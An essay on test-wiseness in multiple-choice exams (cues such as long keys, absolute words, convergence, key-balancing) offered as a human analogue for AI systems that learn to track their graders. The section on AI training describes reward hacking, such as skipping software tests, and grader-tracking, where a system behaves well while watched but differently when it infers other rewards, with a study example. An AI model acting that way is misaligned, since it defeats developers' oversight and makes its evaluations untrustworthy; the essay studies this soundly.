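# Test-wiseness in educational testing as a human precedent for AI systems that track their graders

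## What test-wiseness is and why it is compared with AI training

Test-wiseness is the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the situation in which people sit it, to gain a higher score, apart from any knowledge of the subject. Educational researchers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in multiple-choice exams. A good test-taker can sometimes do without the question altogether. Take the following four options, without the question that goes with them:

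- before breakfast
- on a full stomach
- with meals
- before going to bed

*Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) reproduces a multiple-choice item from work Smith published in 1982. A reader can work out that the correct answer is "before breakfast" without seeing the question. Two of the other options, "on a full stomach" and "with meals", concern food, and the third, "before going to bed", concerns the time of day. "Before breakfast" concerns both, so it alone has something in common with every other option. This pattern is likely because people who write such questions start with the right answer and then think up wrong ones close enough to it to be tempting.

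Testing specialists call the question part of an item the stem, the correct option the key and the wrong options the distractors. A cue is a feature of the item that points to the key but isn't part of what the examiner meant to test. Here the cue is the overlap between food and time. Many cues come from item-writing flaws, which are breaches of the accepted rules for writing test questions. Smith doubted that this kind of overlap is a major flaw, which seems fair, since distractors have to resemble the other options to be plausible. But it helps the examinee in the same way as a more obvious flaw, such as a stem that ends in "an" when only one option begins with a vowel.

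Examiners rarely plant cues on purpose. In *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) concluded from seventh-grade pupils' comments that they were quite good at using cues to find answers, and from teachers' comments that the teachers did not know they were providing them.

### How the definition developed

Scholars disagree about who first described the skill. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, credits Cronbach, who wrote in 1946 about examinees who acquire a systematic way of taking tests and so score higher than their knowledge warrants. Yang starts with the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who in 1951 described two ingredients, shrewdness about when to guess and "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". Thorndike expected both to help on a wide range of tests, and most of all on badly made ones. He also thought test-wiseness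 was a lasting characteristic of the person that would affect almost any score, even if the examiner didn't want it to. He considered it a defect in the score that usually produces "systematic invalid variance", meaning consistent differences between people that have nothing to do with what the test is for.

In 1964, Gibb dropped guessing from the definition of test-wiseness and defined it as the ability to react to secondary cues to one's own advantage. Yang and Nguyen quote this definition differently. Nguyen's version applies only to multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, a limit that Yang's version lacks. Gibb's larger contribution was to make test-wiseness measurable. Gibb planted cues in a test of unfamiliar history questions, so an examinee who did well was unlikely to have done so by knowing history.

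A year later, Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave the definition that researchers have quoted most often since. They described test-wiseness as a capacity to use the "characteristics and formats of the test and/or test taking situation" to get a high score. This is much broader than Gibb's idea, because the situation includes the clock and the marking rules as well as the wording of the questions. An examinee who answers every question because they know wrong answers are not penalized is being test-wise, even if the exam contains no cues. Millman, Bishop and Ebel added that test-wiseness is "logically independent" of knowledge of the subject.

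That claim needs careful reading because, as Nguyen points out, some of the strategies on the three researchers' list require a bit of knowledge. One is to eliminate options known to be wrong and choose among the rest, which is not much use to somebody who can't rule anything out. The claim is easier to defend as a statement about what the word means. Two people can know the same amount of chemistry and still differ in how well they exploit a chemistry exam.

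Another dispute is over whether test-wiseness is a by-product of bad questions, which better questions would eliminate, or a trait of clever examinees, which would persist however much the questions were edited. Sarnacki, who reviewed the field in 1979, thought an adequate account had to include both the test and the person. This seems right, because cues help only when a question contains them and the examinee notices them.

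Not everyone shared Thorndike's disapproval. In 1972, Oakland defined test-wiseness as skill at getting a score "commensurate with the abilities being measured", so that a person who lacks it scores too low. The list by Millman, Bishop and Ebel mostly resolves the disagreement, because it includes two kinds of skill. Pacing oneself, reading the instructions and checking one's answers keep examinees from losing marks that their knowledge should earn, while shrewd guessing and the use of cues gain them additional marks. An examiner can reasonably want every pupil to have the first kind. Cue-using is the skill that makes scores harder to interpret, and it also has a counterpart in AI training.

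### Other ways to get a high score

The testing specialist W. James Popham explained in 1991 that achievement tests exist to let people infer how well a pupil has mastered a whole domain of knowledge or skill, not just the questions on the test. Test-wiseness weakens that inference, but so do other things, and it helps to distinguish them.

The contrast between test-wiseness and subject knowledge is the easiest to check. A pupil who knows the answer and a pupil who spotted the cue tick the same box, so the exam can't be used to tell them apart. If an examiner asks both the same question again without answer options, the pupil who relied on the cue has no basis for an answer.

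Test-wiseness differs from cheating, which breaks the rules of the exam. Somebody who copies from a neighbour uses information that the examiner forbade, whereas a test-wise examinee needs only the exam paper and a pencil. Memorising leaked questions is also cheating, though it can look like test-wiseness because it too earns marks without understanding. But a memorised answer works for only one question, while the "before breakfast" trick can work on questions that nobody has seen before, which is why test-wiseness is interesting.

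Coaching can teach the subject, test-taking tricks, or both. Nobody should object to a tutor who raises a pupil's score by teaching algebra, but a tutor who teaches the pupil to pick the longest option when unsure raises only the score. Testing researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the ability behind them. Because a course can mix both kinds of teaching, a rise in scores afterward does not by itself show which kind caused it. The research literature also mixes the two topics. Pike (1978), in *Short-Term Instruction, Testwiseness, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, reviewed studies of short preparation courses for the American college admissions test and included studies of test-wiseness where they bore on the same question.

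### Construct-irrelevant variance

Testing specialists call the ability that a test is supposed to measure the "construct". They call differences in scores that come from anything else, including test-wiseness, "construct-irrelevant variance".

Suppose two pupils sit an exam of 40 questions with four options each, and each knows the answers to 24. The first guesses blindly on the other 16 and can expect to get 4 right, for a total of 28. The second uses cues to get 8 of the 16 right, then guesses blindly on the remaining 8 and can expect 2 more, for a total of 34. The pupils know the same amount, so the whole six-mark gap is construct-irrelevant.

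Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), distinguished two forms of the problem. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low for some people, as when a science exam is so hard to read that poor readers fail questions whose science they understand. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, and Messick's leading example is an examinee who responds to extraneous clues in the items or their format.

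Messick also specified that this variance is reliable. A pupil who guesses well one day may guess badly the next, and good and bad luck roughly cancel over a long enough exam, but the advantage from reading cues persists. If the examiner doubles the exam to 80 questions of the same kind, the expected gap between the two pupils doubles to twelve marks, and a second exam with the same flaws will rank them in the same order. An examiner who checks only whether the scores are consistent will find that they are, and may well take this as a sign that the exam is sound.

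Whether a skill is construct-irrelevant depends on what the test is supposed to measure, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of a test of what American mathematics teachers call mathematical power, which includes communication.

### The question about AI training

Developers train many current AI systems partly by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and if the score is high, training makes the system more likely to repeat what it did. The grader may be a person, a program that runs checks on computer code, or another AI model. Graders make mistakes, as examiners do, and the training procedure responds only to the score, not to how the system got it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers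 did not intend.

Suppose developers train one system on thousands of tasks, with a different imperfect grader for many of them. The system might learn to do the tasks, if the graders' mistakes are too rare or too scattered to matter. It might instead learn a collection of narrow tricks, each useful only in the setting where it fools the grader. Or it might learn a general habit of doing what graders reward, which it would then apply to new tasks.

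Grader-tracking is behaviour that depends on what a system believes its grader rewards, even where that departs from the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the name reward-seeking for nearly the same idea and begins to measure it in models under training. The study distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A system that learns to mark difficult software tests as "skip", so that they never run and never fail, is reward hacking, but it could do this out of habit, with no notion of a grader. A grader-tracking system, by contrast, may never cheat, so long as it believes that its graders reward honest work.

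This is why the general habit worries people more than the tricks do. A reflex for skipping software tests causes harm only in software, but a system with the general habit can behave exactly like a well-intentioned one while a competent grader is watching, then behave differently when it infers that the grader rewards something else or that nobody is grading. In a small example, Højmark and colleagues asked a model for a random odd number in a setting where a stray block of data suggested that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

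School resembles AI training in that pupils spend years being scored by many imperfect graders. Besides learning their subjects, some pupils develop a knack for exams. This raises the question of what conditions produce that knack, and whether similar conditions hold in AI training.

A test-taking strategy works across many exams when those exams share the flaw it exploits. Suppose every teacher in a school tends to make the correct answer the longest option, perhaps because a correct statement needs more qualifications. This flaw is shared, meaning that it points the same way across many exams and exam writers, so a pupil who always picks the longest option when unsure will gain marks everywhere. If half the teachers in a second school make the correct answer too long and the other half make it too short, the flaws are idiosyncratic, meaning that each belongs to a particular writer or exam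 and is absent or reversed in others. A pupil who uses the same strategy there will gain marks in some classrooms, lose them in others and come out about even.

By the same reasoning, the conjecture for AI is that a system will develop a general habit of doing what graders reward only if grader errors recur across tasks. Training reinforces whatever earns reward. If the same error recurs across many tasks, one way of exploiting it keeps earning reward, and training can build it into a general habit. But if each grader errs in its own direction, a trick that earns reward on one task loses it on the next, and the system should learn either narrow tricks for particular settings or only how to do the tasks themselves.

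The conjecture is plausible, but "test-wise" covers two different skills, and the argument works much better for one of them. Some pupils follow a fixed cue rule, such as picking the longest option, on every exam, whoever wrote it. Others look over their teachers' old papers, notice that one teacher favours dates and another puts the correct answer in the middle, and answer each accordingly. This second skill is examiner modelling, which means working out what a particular examiner tends to reward and supplying it.

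Millman, Bishop and Ebel came close to separating fixed rules from examiner modelling in 1965. They divided their list of strategies into those that do not depend on who made the test and those that do. In the second part, they advised examinees to exploit any "consistent idiosyncrasies of the test constructor". Their first example is that the writer makes the correct answer longer "(shorter)" than the others, so the examinee had to find out which was true of a particular writer. Their division does not match the one between fixed rules and examiner modelling exactly, because the second part also includes watching for absolute words such as "always" and "never", which an examinee could do on any exam without knowing anything about its author.

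Examiner modelling is a problem for the conjecture because it does not require examiners to share flaws. In the school where half the teachers tend to write long correct answers and half tend to write short ones, the fixed rule earns nothing on average, but a pupil who learns each teacher's habits gains marks from all of them. The same errors need not recur, as long as examiners keep having some habits and a pupil can discover them before answering. Grader-tracking in AI systems looks much more like examiner modelling than like a fixed rule, so the conjecture may fail in the case that worries people most.

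Yang surveyed the test-wiseness instruments built since Gibb and found that they most often test for the use of cues such as absurd options, pairs of options that mean the same thing, and words in the question that reappear in the correct answer. An examinee can use all of these cues without knowing who wrote the exam. Decades of research on test-wiseness therefore applies much more directly to fixed cue rules than to the skill of reading an examiner.

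## The cues and how a test-wise examinee uses them

### The 1965 taxonomy

In 1965, Millman, Bishop and Ebel published a list of test-taking strategies that became the standard framework for later research. Four of its six groups of strategies work regardless of who wrote the test, and the other two depend on the test's author or purpose. Yang also sorts the six groups by whether they protect marks the examinee deserves or gain extra ones.

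| | Keeps deserved marks | Gains extra marks |
|---|---|---|
| Works whoever wrote the test | Time use; error avoidance | Guessing; deduction from the options |
| Depends on the author or purpose | Reading the author's intent | Using cues, including the author's habits |

Time use and error avoidance are mostly common sense, such as marking skipped questions so that they are easy to find again.

Some exams use formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With five options, the usual penalty is a quarter of a point. A blind guesser gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point the other four fifths, which averages out at zero. But an examinee who can rule out one option has a one-in-four chance of being right, and expects to gain 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4), or a sixteenth of a point. One who can rule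 out three expects to gain three eighths. Millman, Bishop and Ebel therefore advised guessing even under this penalty, or a harsher one, whenever the examinee can eliminate enough options. Many of the cues below are useful because they eliminate a distractor or two, even though they don't identify the key.

Deduction means reasoning from the logical relations among the options. If two options imply each other, the examinee should accept both or neither. If two contradict each other, at most one can be right. If the examinee knows that two statements are true, the correct option must include both. Millman, Bishop and Ebel's category of deduction also includes using information from other questions on the same test.

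Reading the author's intent mostly helps examinees who know more than the question assumes. The advice is to answer at the level of sophistication the examiner expects. For example, a child who has learned that the spectrum is continuous should still answer "seven" when a primary-school test asks how many colours a rainbow has.

### Why the division matters

Strategies that don't depend on who wrote the test should carry over from one exam to another almost automatically, provided that the format and marking rules stay the same. For example, if two options mean the same thing and only one answer can be right, an examinee can rule out both without knowing anything about the author.

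The 1965 list does not specify the direction of most of a test author's habits, just as it does not specify whether the correct option tends to be longer or shorter. An author may include more false statements or more true ones, place the correct option among similar options or apart from them, and favour stock phrases or avoid them. An examinee therefore has to model the particular examiner to use this advice.

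But people who later tested or taught the skill often fixed the direction in advance. In Millman's 1966 test of the ability to exploit these habits, as Yang describes it, the right answer was always the longer option, the more carefully qualified one, the middle of an ordered set or one of a pair of opposites. On questions with the length cue, an examinee who arrived with the rule "pick the longest" could do as well as one who worked out the habit during the test. Guides for question writers also fix the direction. *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from NCCPA, the American body that certifies physician assistants, warns about correct answers that are too long but not about ones that are too short.

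If question writers need a warning in only one direction, their habits are probably less personal than the 1965 wording suggests. Finding out how often real exams contain each flaw would require counting, but there is reason to expect many flaws to point the same way, because question writers face the same constraints. The key has to be true, and writers usually write it first and then have to come up with three or four wrong answers. Most of the cues result from these constraints.

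### When an examinee turns to cues

In 1991, Rogers and Bateson proposed a model of how a test-wise person answers a question, which Yang later used as the framework for a study of Chinese students. In this model, the examinee first tries to answer from knowledge. If that fails, they go through the strategies they know until they find one that matches a cue in the question. If none does, they eliminate the options they can and guess among the rest. A test-naive examinee who doesn't know the answer guesses at random or leaves the question blank.

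The University of Minnesota's student handout *Test Wiseness* recommends the same order. It cautions students to use the clues only if they are still very unsure after trying to work out the answer logically.

### Cues in the wording of the key

**A longer or more qualified key.** Consider an invented question:

Inflation is:
- a fall in wages
- a sustained rise in the general level of prices, as distinct from a rise in the price of one good
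- a tax on savings
- a shortage of coins

Somebody who has never heard of inflation can pick the second option by its length. The right answer is often longer because the writer has to qualify it to make it true, while a wrong answer can be short. The NBME (2021), the American board that develops medical licensing exams, adds in its guide for question writers that many of them are teachers, who like to put extra instruction and caveats into the right answer. NCCPA notes that an examinee can use this cue without reading any of the question. The examinee only has to believe that writers tend to make the right answer longer, and a writer who knows the trick can mislead them by padding a wrong answer.

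**Absolute words.** The same pressure has the reverse effect on wrong answers. Take this item:

Migrating birds:
- always fly at night
- never rest on water
- often follow coastlines
- all fly south in winter

A question writer can quickly make a plausible statement definitely false by adding "always" or "never". NBME also attributes absolute words to the layout of the question. If the stem stops before the verb, the writer has to compose a complete claim for every option, and absolute words tend to appear in those claims.

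The examinee needs to know that a single exception makes an absolute claim false, while a claim with "often" can be true despite many exceptions. The University of Minnesota handout drills this with true-or-false statements such as "July is always a summer month", which is false, presumably because of the Southern Hemisphere. Assuming that absolute statements are false is less safe in subjects with universal truths, such as geometry, where a square always has four sides.

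**A word repeated in the stem and the key** can give the answer away. An exam might ask what a seismologist studies and offer volcanoes, seismic waves, fossils and tides. An examinee can match "seismologist" to "seismic" without knowing any geology. The word probably recurs because the writer took the question and its answer from the same textbook passage and the distractors from elsewhere. Sometimes only the meaning of a root recurs. NBME gives the example of a stem that mentions bone pain and a key that begins with "osteo-". An examinee has to know what "osteo-" means to use that cue, and anyone who does has probably learned some medicine.

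### Cues in the distractors

**Absurd options.** Suppose a question asks who composed *Carmen* and offers Bizet, Gounod, Massenet and Napoleon, because the writer thought of two good distractors and needed a third. NBME finds that writers often add options with no merit just to bring the total to five. An examinee who knows nothing about opera but knows that Napoleon was not a composer can cross him out, which raises the chance of a correct guess from a quarter to a third.

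**Two options that mean the same.**

A nocturnal animal:
- eats only meat
- sleeps in trees
- is strictly carnivorous
- is active at night

The first and third options make the same claim. Since the question has only one right answer, both must be wrong. A writer who runs out of ideas can easily create such a pair by rephrasing a distractor. To use this cue, the examinee has to know what "carnivorous" means and that the exam allows one answer per question.

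This rule, that two options with the same meaning can both be eliminated, is easy to confuse with another that gives the opposite advice. NCCPA warns that a pair of similar options suggests that the key is one of the two, which leaves the examinee with an even chance of guessing it. The rules are compatible if "similar" here refers to options that look alike but differ in meaning, since the writer may have made one by altering the other. An examinee who confuses the two rules may eliminate the key.

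**Opposite options.** An exam might ask how ice compares with liquid water and offer "denser", "less dense", "saltier" and "more acidic". Reversing the correct answer is an easy way to write a distractor, so a test-wise examinee concentrates on the first two options.

The 1965 taxonomy lists opposites twice, and the two entries support different conclusions. An examinee can deduce that at most one of "denser" and "less dense" is right, but both would be wrong if ice had exactly the density of water. The stronger conclusion, that one of them is the key, depends on the habits of test writers unless the options cover every possibility. If the writer replaced "saltier" with "equally dense", the three density options would cover every possibility and the examinee could eliminate "more acidic" with certainty. In an NBME example about a drug's effect on potassium in urine, the amount must rise,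 fall or stay the same, so an examinee can reject the two remaining options without knowing what the drug is.

**Grammatical mismatch.**

A glacier moves mainly because of:
- it melts in summer
- gravity
- the wind pushes it
- it is slippery

Only "gravity" can grammatically follow "because of", so an examinee with an ear for the language can choose it without knowing any physics. NBME attributes such errors to item writers who pay more attention to the key than to the distractors. Writers can catch them by reading each option aloud after the stem.

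In 1992 Allan tested 51 first-year college students in Hong Kong whose first language was Cantonese. Yang reports how consistently they handled each type of cue across questions, on a scale with a maximum of 1: 0.71 for grammatical cues, 0.37 for resemblances between the stem and the correct answer, and 0.19 for options with the same meaning. Allan suspected that the students didn't know English well enough to recognise synonyms or take compound words apart. If so, a flaw that native speakers can exploit may be little help to people taking the exam in a second language.

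### Cues in the arrangement of the test

**One question can give away the answer to another.** For example, question 5 asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and question 31 asks why navies began to carry lemon juice, "a source of the vitamin C that prevents scurvy". An examinee who understands question 31 and connects it with question 5 can go back and answer the earlier question correctly without having studied nutrition. This happens because test writers compose questions one at a time, sometimes in teams, and each stem needs some background.

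**The position of the key.**

How many bones does an adult human normally have?
- (a) 106
- (b) 156
- (c) 206
- (d) 256
- (e) 306

The answer is 206, which is in the middle of both the list and the range. Writers often produce this pattern when they start with the right number and think up wrong ones on both sides of it. They also favour middle positions when the options aren't numbers. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, report that people writing a question put the answer in a central position up to three or four times as often as at either end, with little or no awareness of doing so. Nguyen cites Jones and Kaufman, who in 1975 observed inexperienced writers hiding the answer at B or C, probably because they felt it would be too obvious at A or D. An examinee who knows nothing about the subject can exploit this habit by guessing a middle option.

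Professional testing agencies know about the bias towards the middle, and many correct it by balancing the key, arranging the questions so that each letter is right about equally often. Bar-Hillel and Attali showed that this creates a new cue. They examined ten real papers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and found that the right answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row, and that every position held the right answer at least once, even in the shortest sections. This pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so they inferred that the test's makers were balancing the key.

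They then described what they call the Underdog strategy. The examinee answers every question they can, counts how often each letter appears among those answers, and chooses the rarest letter for all the rest. If the key is perfectly balanced and only one question remains, that letter is the correct answer.

Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 examinees at each of nine levels of knowledge. Those who knew a tenth of the answers guessed right 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and those who knew nine tenths guessed right 33% of the time. Examinees who knew more had fewer questions left to guess, so the strategy added a fairly similar amount at every level, 10 to 16 points on the verbal part of the SAT. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no sign of the strategy in published lists of test-wise advice, including the 1965 taxonomy.

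The strategy is also hard to place in that taxonomy because it depends on who made the test, but through an agency's policy rather than an individual writer's taste. An examinee who learned it could have used it on every paper the agency balanced this way.

### Smith's convergence strategy

The "before breakfast" example illustrates a cue missing from the 1965 list. Smith (1980, 1982) proposed that a test-wise examinee looks for the option related in some way to each of the others. One way to do this is to list the options' features and count the connections.

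| Option | Concerns food | Concerns time of day | Other options that share a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| before breakfast | yes | yes | 3 |
| on a full stomach | yes | no | 2 |
| with meals | yes | no | 2 |
| before going to bed | no | yes | 1 |

"Before breakfast" is the best guess if the writer made the distractors by varying it. Keeping the food and changing the rest gives "with meals" or "on a full stomach". Keeping the time of day and dropping the food gives "before going to bed". Each distractor shares something with the key, but the distractors need not share anything with one another, so the key has the most in common with the other options.

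NBME, which considers this flaw frequent, gives a harder example. The question asks where and in what form local anaesthetics work best, and has these options:

- anionic form, inside the nerve membrane
- cationic form, inside the nerve membrane
- cationic form, outside the nerve membrane
- uncharged form, inside the nerve membrane
- uncharged form, outside the nerve membrane

"Inside" appears three times and "outside" twice, so the examinee favours "inside". "Anionic" appears only once, so the examinee rules it out. The cationic and uncharged forms appear twice each. Breaking the tie takes some school chemistry, because the examinee has to notice that anions and cations both carry a charge, which makes three charged options against two uncharged ones. This points to the cationic form acting from inside, which is the keyed answer.

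White and Zammarelli (1981) noticed the same pattern as Smith. In *Convergence principles*, they argued that the answer options of some common intelligence tests contain enough information to identify the correct answer without the question. They stated three principles for finding it using set theory, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea.

Convergence matters for generality because better question-writing may not remove it. Nguyen draws on a review by Flippo and colleagues to contrast it with other cues. An editor can remove a stray "always" or a grammatical mismatch without harming the question, but removing every resemblance between the key and the distractors may leave distractors that nobody would choose.

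In one of two tests of the strategy, Smith showed adults only the options and asked them to pick the right answer without the stem. They picked it more often than chance would predict. This shows that the options contained usable information, but not that anyone uses it in a real exam, where the stem is available and time is short.

The other study came closer to real conditions. Smith taught one group of high school students to look for the point where the options converge, and gave a comparison group general instruction in taking tests. Nguyen reports that, after adjustment for earlier scores on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, the convergence group gained 39 points more on the verbal part of the SAT. The training had no effect on mathematics scores. Because the comparison group also received instruction, a general boost from attending a class is a less likely explanation for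 the difference.

Even so, 39 points is a surprisingly large gain from one trick. Bar-Hillel and Attali reckon that the Underdog strategy's 10 to 16 points are about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching on the verbal test, which implies that coaching adds around ten points or fewer. Smith's gain would be about four times the coaching effect. The result is good evidence that convergence can work on a professionally written exam, but the exact size of the gain deserves caution until somebody repeats the trial.

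The way writers produce wrong answers to arithmetic questions helps explain the absence of any gain in mathematics. In *Multiple-Choice Answers*, Smith (1998) printed the options of five questions from Ohio's high school graduation test without their stems and invited readers to find the answers. Smith suggested that many multiple-choice tests of knowledge really test general intelligence. The questions also serve as a small, informal test of convergence, which does not work very well on them.

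Counting shared parts works on a question about converting grams to kilograms, with the options 7000, 0.0007, 0.007 and 2. Three options share a seven, and the correct answer, 0.007, is the middle of those three in size. The method fails on a question about rainfall, with the options 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches, because it favours the two that end in 7/8 and the correct answer is 2 5/8.

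Another of the Ohio questions suggests a reason. A repair bill of $92.56 includes $31.72 for parts, and the rest pays for 2.4 hours of labour. The question asks for the hourly charge, which is $25.35. Each distractor is the result of a particular mistake. Dividing the whole bill by the hours gives $38.57, dividing the cost of the parts by the hours gives $13.22, and forgetting to divide gives $60.84. The writer seems to have worked out these wrong answers from mistakes pupils might make, rather than by altering the right answer. Distractors made this way would not tend to cluster around the key. If the writers of the SAT's mathematics questions worked similarly, Smith's students would have found little convergence to exploit.

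## Partial knowledge and the line between using cues and reasoning

In a 1965 article, Millman, Bishop and Ebel called test-wiseness logically independent of subject knowledge, but they also noted that deduction and most kinds of cue-using work only for an examinee who knows a little about the subject.

In 1996 Rogers and Yang argued that the contradiction is only apparent. They took "independent" to mean that examinees can use the strategies in any subject. The rule about absurd options is the same in music as in chemistry, but an examinee needs to know some music to apply it to a music question. Pacing, checking and deciding when to guess need no subject knowledge.

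This makes the 1965 article consistent, but it doesn't settle how an examiner should interpret a mark that somebody earned by combining a cue with a little knowledge. Rogers and Bateson addressed that problem in 1991 and concluded that test-wise reasoning depends on partial knowledge, which is relevant to the question but not enough to answer it. An examinee with both partial knowledge and test-wiseness should therefore do better on flawed questions than an examinee with only one of them.

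### How knowledge enters the search for a cue

Rogers and Bateson revised a model that Smith published in 1980. In their model, a test-wise examinee tries knowledge first, then cues, then guessing. At each step the examinee decides what to try next and when to give up, and they call this part of the process the cognitive monitor.

Partial knowledge helps test-takers find cues, because they can't notice that "strictly carnivorous" repeats "eats only meat" unless they know what "carnivorous" means. It also helps when they find no cue, since they may still be able to rule out an option or two. Rogers and Bateson call a random choice among the remaining options an educated guess.

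To check the model, they gave 936 twelfth-grade pupils from ten schools in British Columbia a 24-question test of four strategies: eliminating absurd options, eliminating options that mean the same, choosing between opposites, and matching words in the stem and the options. They kept the content obscure, apart from some options that any pupil would recognise as wrong. They then asked 77 of the pupils to think aloud while answering 14 questions with planted flaws. Yang describes the 77 in one place as randomly chosen and in another as the 36 highest and 41 lowest scorers. The second description is more likely to be correct, since the analysis compares high scorers with low ones.

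The high scorers used the strategies much more than the low scorers did. Most pupils who couldn't answer from knowledge crossed out at least one option and guessed among the rest, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence that pupils can work this way, but weaker evidence that they usually do. Every question had a flaw to find, and pupils who have to explain each choice to an interviewer may look harder for a reason than they would in a silent exam.

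### The parts of a score

Rogers and Bateson also used the model to split an examinee's score into four parts:

total score = answers known + answers found by cues + educated guesses that turn out right + blind guesses that turn out right

In an invented example, two students take an exam of 40 questions with four options each. The exam is supposed to measure only how many answers they know, and both know 22. One student is test-wise, and the other guesses blindly on the other 18.

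| | Test-wise student | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 22 questions, 22 marks | 22 questions, 22 marks |
| Finds the answer by a cue | 6 questions, 6 marks | none |
| Narrows the choice to two options | 6 questions, 3 marks expected | none |
| Guesses among all four options | 6 questions, 1.5 marks expected | 18 questions, 4.5 marks expected |
| **Expected total** | **32.5** | **26.5** |

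The test-wise student expects six more marks, 4.5 from the cues and 1.5 from the educated guesses. The cues add only 4.5 because six blind guesses would have earned 1.5 marks anyway.

Some of the six marks may depend on partial knowledge as well as test-wiseness, even though the two students know the same amount. Suppose that two of the six cues were purely a matter of form, such as an overlong key, while the other four cues and all the educated guesses required some partial knowledge. A third student, who knows the same 22 answers and every trick but nothing else about the subject, would find two answers by cues, guess blindly on the remaining 16 questions and expect a total of 28. Test-wiseness alone is then worth 1.5 marks. The blind guesser has partial knowledge but never uses it, and so gains nothing from it. Together, test-wiseness and partial knowledge are worth six marks, and there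 is no principled way to divide the extra 4.5 between them.

An examiner sees only the total score, so the size of each part is usually estimated by asking people how they chose their answers. *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates on Items of Varying Difficulty* followed each question with another about whether the test-taker had guessed and, if so, whether the guess was random, cued or informed by partial knowledge.

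Such reports are useful, but their categories can be hard to apply. Yang interviewed three students in Shanghai who eliminated two wrong answers about Russia and Austria because they misread "Austria" as "Australia". They reasoned correctly that Russia had never been at war with Australia. It isn't obvious which of the four parts that mark belongs to.

### Test-wiseness and the TOEFL

Those interviews were part of a study of whether Rogers and Bateson's model holds for other examinees and for a professionally written exam. Yang chose the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which about 800,000 people a year took in the 1990s, many of them to get into North American universities. At a school in Shanghai, 390 students on a TOEFL preparation course took a 26-question test of test-wiseness. They then took a TOEFL paper that the American Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces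 the exam, had used in 1995. Their average TOEFL score of 547 was close to the Chinese average of 532.

Yang and a second judge looked for questions open to test-wiseness by separately trying to answer the listening and reading questions from the options alone. They agreed 81% of the time and discussed the rest. Yang then kept only the questions on which the students' answers showed a matching pattern, such as an absurd option that almost nobody chose. This left 24 of the 50 listening questions and 32 of the 50 reading questions. Absurd options accounted for 36 of these 56 questions and opposites for 12.

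The students did better on the susceptible questions than on the others, by 69.6% to 62.5% in listening and by 80.4% to 76.1% in reading. The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful, because Yang gives a mean of 62.0% for the whole listening section, which is impossible if both parts averaged higher. A question with a distractor that nobody chooses is also likely to be easy, whatever the reason.

A more serious problem is that if students were using cues to get these questions right, the test of test-wiseness should have predicted success on them better than on the rest, and it barely did. In listening, its correlation with scores was 0.30 for both the susceptible questions and the others. In reading, it was 0.38 for the susceptible questions and 0.34 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test of test-wiseness was an unreliable measure, which would have lowered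 all four correlations, but by about the same proportion.

Yang accepted that the susceptible questions might have been easier, and used interviews to look further. About ten days later, 23 students with high test-wiseness scores and 17 with low ones thought aloud while answering 13 questions from the test of test-wiseness and 22 from the TOEFL. The test-wise group did better by at least ten percentage points on 15 of the 22 TOEFL questions, and never did worse. It had this advantage on ten of the 14 questions with cues and five of the eight without. Because the advantage appeared almost as often on questions without cues, it probably came mostly from knowing more English.

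The students' explanations support this. One question asked for the meaning of "staggering" in a passage about the aftermath of the American Civil War, with the options "specialized", "confusing", "various" and "overwhelming". Twelve students in each group tried elimination. It worked for eight of the test-wise students but only one in the other group. Most of the remaining eleven in that group worked out that the word meant something like "so many and very difficult", but they eliminated "overwhelming" because they didn't know the word well enough to recognise it as the answer.

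General knowledge mattered too. One question on the test of test-wiseness was about Wordsworth's poem *The Prelude*, and one wrong option was that Hemingway had influenced him. Ten of the 23 test-wise students knew that Wordsworth had died before Hemingway was born, compared with two of the 17 others.

Yang concluded that the test-wise students differed more in how well they used a strategy than in how often they used it, and that success depended heavily on partial knowledge. If that knowledge is part of the ability the TOEFL measures, the score may still be a valid indicator of a person's English. Otherwise, the score is too high for reasons unrelated to English.

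The interviews contain examples of cue use, reasoning, and cases in between. A student who knows "overwhelming" and uses it to settle the "staggering" question deserves at least part of the mark, because an English exam should reward vocabulary. In the listening section, 14 of the 23 test-wise students heard that a cave was dark and matched this to an option about a lack of light. That takes some understanding of English, though not of the whole talk. On another question, about why the speaker showed a photograph, 11 of them picked the option containing "size" because they had heard the word "size". This is much closer to pure cue use, since it would work for a student who caught only that word.

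Noticing a cue can also require background knowledge that no subject exam covers. Only 21% of the 390 students scored above chance on the questions where absolute words gave away the wrong options. More than half of the students interviewed saw nothing suspicious in words such as "all" and "never" when the option concerned laws, or politics in wartime. Yang attributes this partly to their historical and political background. Yang also offers a simpler explanation, which is that the TOEFL paper contained no cues of this kind, so there was no reason to teach them in the course.

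### Answering reading questions without the passage

Reading comprehension exams are a hard case for distinguishing cues from reasoning, because the examiner wants to measure reasoning about a text. On the SAT, students used to read a passage and answer several multiple-choice questions about it. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) had students answer these questions without the passages.

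In two experiments with 197 college students, scores without the passages were well above chance and correlated with the students' verbal SAT scores. Questions that were hard without the passage also tended to be hard for ordinary candidates who had it. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the reading section depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

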